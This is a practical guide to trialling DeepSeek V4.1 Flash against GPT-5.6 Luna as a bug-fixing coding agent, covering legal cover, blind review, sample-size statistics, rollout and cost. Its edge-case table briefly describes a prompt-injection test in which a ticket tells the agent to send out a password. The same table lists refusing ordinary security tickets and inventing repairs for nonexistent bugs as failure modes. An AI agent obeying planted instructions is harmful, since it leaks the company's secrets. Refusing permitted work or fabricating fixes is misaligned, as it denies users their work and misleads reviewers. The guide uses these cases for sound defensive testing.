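DeepSeek users have less legal protection than OpenAI's API customers if the model reproduces copyrighted text or code. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) cover API customers against claims that the output infringes someone's intellectual property, with exceptions such as cases where the customer should have known about the infringement. DeepSeek offers no such cover. Its API terms exclude any guarantee that outputs are "non-infringing" and require customers to compensate DeepSeek if their own violation of someone's rights leads to a claim against it. A company that runs the weights itself has no supplier to cover it, though some hosting providers may offer cover in their contracts. For a company that sells software, such cover could be worth more than the few cents it saves on each task by using DeepSeek.

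## How to run a trial on the buyer's own work

Only a trial on a company's own bugs can show whether V4.1 Flash would fix them more cheaply than the model it already uses. In *DeepSeek releases DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, the consultancy DataNorth AI advised buyers to test the model on their own code, in their own scaffold, before giving it any real work. The consultancy would start by measuring the cost per completed task. In the example used here, a company's agent runs on GPT-5.6 Luna and fixes faults reported in tickets for its billing software. The company wants to know whether to switch to V4.1 Flash.

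### Choosing the tickets

The company draws tickets at random from the past six months, because recent tickets about private code are unlikely to be in either model's training data. The sample has to include tickets that the current agent failed to fix, because leaving them out would make Luna look better than it is.

Each attempt starts from the code as it stood before the repair. The company removes the later Git history, as DeepSeek did in its benchmarks, and any comments engineers added to the ticket while working on it, because either could reveal the answer.

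The company also sets aside about 50 tickets for a pilot, in which it adapts the agent's instructions to V4.1 Flash. It has probably spent months adjusting those instructions to Luna, so leaving them unchanged would put the new model at a disadvantage. The pilot tickets can't count towards the final result.

Some tickets have the same cause. If a faulty tax table led to five tickets, a model that understands the table will probably fix all five, so together they provide little more evidence than one. The simplest solution is to keep one ticket from each group. A company that keeps them all needs clustered standard errors, which account for related tasks. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that this correction could triple the standard error on a real benchmark.

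### Keeping the conditions equal

Both models run in the same version of the scaffold, with the same tools and limits on time and rounds. The company also fixes the reasoning effort at the level it plans to use later. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that in DeepSeek's tests of coding scaffolds, success generally rose with effort but often levelled off or dipped at intermediate settings. A result at maximum effort is therefore a poor predictor of performance at a lower setting.

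Customers of DeepSeek's API can't pin the checkpoint, so they should finish the trial within a week or two and start again if DeepSeek replaces the checkpoint before then. Alternating tickets between the two models tests both during the same busy and quiet hours.

### Deciding what counts as a success

The company writes its acceptance rules before the first run. For example, it might accept a repair if it passes tests the agent couldn't see or change and an engineer would use it after at most five minutes of corrections.

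Automated tests alone let through too many bad code changes. METR, a research organisation, asked four open-source maintainers to review 296 AI-written changes for *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the automated tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistent reviewing. Some changes broke other code or didn't fix the reported problem, and others were badly written. The models dated from 2024 and 2025, so V4.1 Flash may do better.

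Tests can also reject good repairs. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that engineers often write tests to check one particular change, so a different but valid solution can fail. This seems to be the smaller problem, since METR found it in only one of 27 issues. An engineer should still look at a sample of the failed repairs.

Reviewers shouldn't know which model wrote a repair, so the company removes model names and leftover debugging files, then shuffles the repairs. A different engineer should review each of the two repairs for a ticket, because an engineer who has just studied the ticket will judge the second repair faster.

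It also helps to include some of the original human repairs among the patches the engineers review. METR's reviewers accepted only 68% of human changes that the projects had already adopted, which shows how strict or inconsistent reviewers can be. If the company's engineers accept 80% of the human repairs and 60% of a model's, the model's acceptance rate is 75% of the human rate.

METR didn't let the agents revise their work after a review. If the company's engineers normally send a repair back with comments, the trial should allow one revision and include its cost.

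### What to record

| Measurement | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Accepted on the first attempt, and after retries | Success rate |
| New input, cached input and output tokens | Token cost, at the rates for the hours when the agent will work |
| Share of input from the cache | Finding faults in the scaffold that make every request expensive |
| Time from start to finished repair | Whether engineers have to wait |
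| Number of retries and failed requests | Reliability of the provider |
| Review minutes, including for rejected repairs | Checking cost |
| Reason for each rejection | Separating poor style from dangerous errors |

A trial should count first attempts and retries separately because agents are inconsistent. *ORAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of business planning problems, ran DeepSeek's V4 Pro in Claude Code three times on the same 107 tasks. The agent solved 47 tasks at least once but only 14 all three times. A company could therefore get many more successes by allowing three attempts instead of one, but only if it can test which attempt worked.

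The company also has to decide beforehand which runs count. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against picking the best run after seeing the results, which makes an agent look better than it is.

### How many tickets the trial needs

Suppose Luna fixes 70% of tickets and the company wants to know whether V4.1 Flash fixes 75%. By convention, a trial should have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size (power) and a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none (significance level). In the sample-size calculation, these two choices give the factor (1.96 + 0.84)², or about 7.85.

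If each model works on its own sample of tickets, the number needed per model is

n = 7.85 × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.05² ≈ 1,250.

Giving both models the same tickets requires far fewer, because an unusually hard ticket is then hard for both. What matters is how often exactly one of them succeeds. If that happens on 15% of the tickets, V4.1 Flash alone might fix 10% and Luna alone 5%, which gives the five-point difference. The number of tickets is then

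n = 7.85 × 0.15 / 0.05² ≈ 470.

A disagreement rate of 15% may be too low. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that the variance of the difference between their scores on a question is usually close to p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. For success rates of 70% to 75%, this implies that the models disagree on about 20% of tickets, which raises the number of tickets needed to about 630.

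| Share of tickets that only one model fixes | To detect 3 points | To detect 5 points | To detect 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1,310 | 470 | 120 |
| 20% | 1,740 | 630 | 160 |
| 40% | 3,490 | 1,260 | 310 |

The last row is roughly what would happen if one model's success on a ticket were unrelated to the other's, in which case using the same tickets for both models would save nothing.

Common sample-size calculators can give half the number of tasks needed to compare two models on the same tasks. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, tried five formulas and tools on two models with success rates of 65% and 60%. The correct number was 1,028 tasks, but three of the five were designed for separate samples and led to 515 when Kotawala applied a standard adjustment for shared tasks.

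The analysis uses only the tickets on which the models disagree. Suppose that, out of 630 tickets, V4.1 Flash alone fixes 79 and Luna alone fixes 47. The test statistic is

z = (79 − 47) / √(79 + 47) ≈ 2.85.

A z-score above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level, so V4.1 Flash is very probably better on this kind of ticket. Its lead is 5.1 points, with a 95% interval from about 1.6 to 8.6. The company should fix the number of tickets in advance, because stopping as soon as the result looks significant would make a false positive more likely.

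### What a 50-ticket pilot can establish

If two models get different results on 20% of the tickets in a 50-ticket trial, the trial has only about a one-in-eight chance of detecting a real five-point difference in their fix rates. The difference would have to be about 18 points for that chance to reach 80%. A pilot in which V4.1 Flash fixes 37 tickets and Luna fixes 35 therefore gives no reason to prefer either model.

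A pilot is much better at finding common problems than rare ones. If a fault in tool calls spoils 5% of repairs, a 50-ticket pilot has a 92% chance of showing it at least once. But if the agent doesn't wrongly delete a file in any of the 50 tickets, the true rate of wrongful deletions could still be almost 6%.

The pilot also gives a first estimate of token use, cache hits and review time. These may differ between models by a factor of two or more, and 50 tickets are usually enough to detect a difference that large. The buyer can use the pilot to estimate how often the models disagree, and from that, how many tickets the main trial needs.

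### Why repeated runs aren't new tickets

Running each of the 50 tickets ten times gives 500 results, but much less information than running 500 different tickets once each. If the company happened to choose 50 easy tickets, running them again won't make the sample more typical.

In Miller's example with 198 questions, the smallest difference the test can reliably detect is 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 points with ten answers per question. A company that wrongly treated the 1,980 answers as independent would calculate about 4.2 points and overestimate the precision of its trial.

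Repeated runs do reduce another kind of noise, the random variation in an agent's score from one run to the next. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) ran coding agents ten times on the same 500 tasks and found that an agent's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to zero didn't eliminate the variation. In one pair of runs at that setting, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens and then differed by a few words. One run then searched a single file and failed, while the other searched more widely and fixed the bug.

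Wang found that when two models do the same tasks, this run-to-run noise is usually larger than the noise from the choice of tasks, so repeated runs can help a company that has too few tickets. If run-to-run noise made up two-thirds of the variance, three runs per ticket would reduce the number of tickets needed from 630 to about 350. But each model would make 1,050 attempts, and engineers would have to review most of them. A company with enough tickets is better off using new ones than repeating runs.

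To analyse repeated runs correctly, the company averages each ticket's results and then compares the models ticket by ticket. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that handles both shared and repeated tasks.

### Tests for less common problems

A random sample may contain few of the cases where V4.1 Flash is most likely to fail. The company can add about 30 tickets of each kind below and report those results separately, so they don't distort the overall success rate.

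| Test | What the agent gets | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Long documents | The same question with one relevant page, then with the whole 100,000-token specification | Right with the page, wrong with the specification |
| Interrupted work | A long ticket that the agent resumes after an hour | A worse result than without the break |
| Images | A ticket whose error message appears only in a screenshot | The agent misreads or ignores it |
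| Refusals | Ordinary tickets about passwords or security flaws | The agent refuses to do the work |
| Wrong answers | Reports of bugs that don't exist, or tickets that lack essential information | The agent invents a repair instead of reporting the problem |
| Planted instructions | A ticket that tells the agent to send out a password | The agent obeys |

The long-document test should ask each question twice, once with the full specification and once with only the relevant page. If the model also fails with the single page, the length of the specification isn't the cause. The documents should be far longer than the 16,384 tokens that the model's later searches can cover in full.

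Refusals can come from the model or from the provider. In November, DeepSeek added an optional safety check to its API, which returns a refusal marker if it finds a risk. A company that plans to use the check should turn it on for the trial and make sure the scaffold recognises the marker. Otherwise, the agent might paste the marker into the ticket as an answer.

Thirty tickets are enough to reveal a common weakness but too few to prove that a weakness is rare. If the model passes all 30, its true failure rate could still be nearly 10%.

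### A decision rule

The company should agree on its thresholds before it sees any results. The figures here are examples, and a company whose mistakes are expensive would choose stricter ones.

| Check | Switch only if |
|---|---|
| Legal clearance | The company's lawyers have approved this way of using the model, for this data and these customers |
| Quality | The 95% interval rules out a success rate more than five points below the current model's |
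| Serious faults | The agent leaked or destroyed no data and obeyed no planted instructions |
| Cost | The total cost per ticket is at least 5% lower |

Legal clearance comes first. Approval for a European host doesn't cover DeepSeek's own API.

The total cost includes tokens, checking and the manual work that follows a failure. Using the earlier estimates of 14 cents per repair for Luna and 5 cents for V4.1 Flash off-peak, with $5 for checking and $50 for a manual repair, the costs per ticket are:

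- Luna, at 70% success: $0.14 + $5 + 0.30 × $50 = $20.14
- V4.1 Flash, at 75% success: $0.05 + $5 + 0.25 × $50 = $17.55

V4.1 Flash would be 13% cheaper and pass the cost check, but at equal success rates it would be 0.4% cheaper and fail. If its success rate fell by one percentage point, that would cost the company 50 cents per ticket, more than five times what it saves on tokens.

If V4.1 Flash fails overall but does well on one type of ticket, the company should confirm that result on new tickets before using the model for that type alone. With enough types, one will probably look good by chance.

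### A limited rollout with a fallback model

If V4.1 Flash passes, the company gives it a random 10% of new tickets, starting with areas where a mistake is easy to reverse. Luna handles the rest and takes over when the API fails, V4.1 Flash refuses a ticket, or two repairs in a row fail the tests.

The rollout shows how the agent handles new kinds of tickets and how engineers work with it when they aren't following a trial protocol. It doesn't measure small differences well. At 1,000 tickets a month, a 10% rollout covers only 100 tickets, so a success rate of about 70% would have a margin of error of nine percentage points either way.

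The company should set simple rules for stopping the trial. It might return all tickets to Luna after one data leak, after two faults that reach customers, or if the success rate falls below 60% over 100 tickets. If none of this happens in a month, it can raise Flash's share of tickets to half and later to nearly all. Permanently sending a few percent of tickets to Luna would show whether the fallback still works.

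### A short test for each new checkpoint

DeepSeek has replaced its Flash checkpoints after about six weeks, and a company can't repeat a 630-ticket trial that often. It can instead keep a regression set, a fixed group of tasks that it reruns after every change. Forty tickets that V4.1 Flash fixed in five out of five runs would make a good set, because the model rarely fails on such tickets.

Some of the 40 will have passed partly by luck, so the company should run the unchanged model on the set again to see how many failures are normal. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses the same precaution, comparing a model with itself before looking for changes between versions. It also sets in advance the largest difference that counts as no meaningful change. Customers of DeepSeek's API need to do this repeat run before an update, while the old checkpoint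 is still available.

Suppose the unchanged model passes 97% of the time. The company could investigate whenever a new checkpoint fails five or more of the 40 tickets. This rule would cause a false alarm in fewer than one update in 100. It would detect a fall to 85% about three times in four, but would probably miss a fall to 93%. The set should also include a few of the long-document, image and refusal tests, and the company should record the tokens used per ticket.

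### When the trial costs more than it saves

For a company that already uses a cheap model, a careful trial can easily cost more than the switch would save. The estimate below assumes 630 tickets per model, engineers at $50 an hour and a fixed legal fee.

| First-year cost | Amount |
|---|---|
| Reviewing 1,260 repairs at $5 each | $6,300 |
| Tokens for both models | $120 |
| Preparing the tickets and scaffold, 80 hours | $4,000 |
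| Legal and security review | $5,000 |
| Eight runs of the regression set at $300 each | $2,400 |
| Total | $17,820 |

Tokens make up less than 1% of this. To recover the total within a year, the company needs a monthly volume of

tickets per month = $17,820 / (12 × saving per ticket).

| Result of the switch | Saving per ticket | Tickets per month to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Lower token cost only | $0.09 | 16,500 |
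| One more success per 100 tickets | $0.59 | 2,500 |
| Five more successes per 100 tickets | $2.59 | 570 |

A company with 100 tickets a month would save $108 a year on tokens and should probably keep its current model. It would also need more than six months to collect 630 tickets.

Even above these volumes, the company may decide to stay with Luna after the trial. If it gives V4.1 Flash a 50% chance of passing, it needs about twice as many tickets for the trial to recover its cost on average. The figures in the table are also based on the full saving starting at once, but the limited rollout would delay it.

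If a company with 600 tickets a month switched without a trial and V4.1 Flash turned out to be five points worse, it would lose about $17,000 a year, almost as much as the trial costs. The company can also reuse the tickets and acceptance rules to test the next model, although it should replace older tickets over time. If it expects to compare cheap models every few months, this spreads the cost of preparing the first trial over several decisions.
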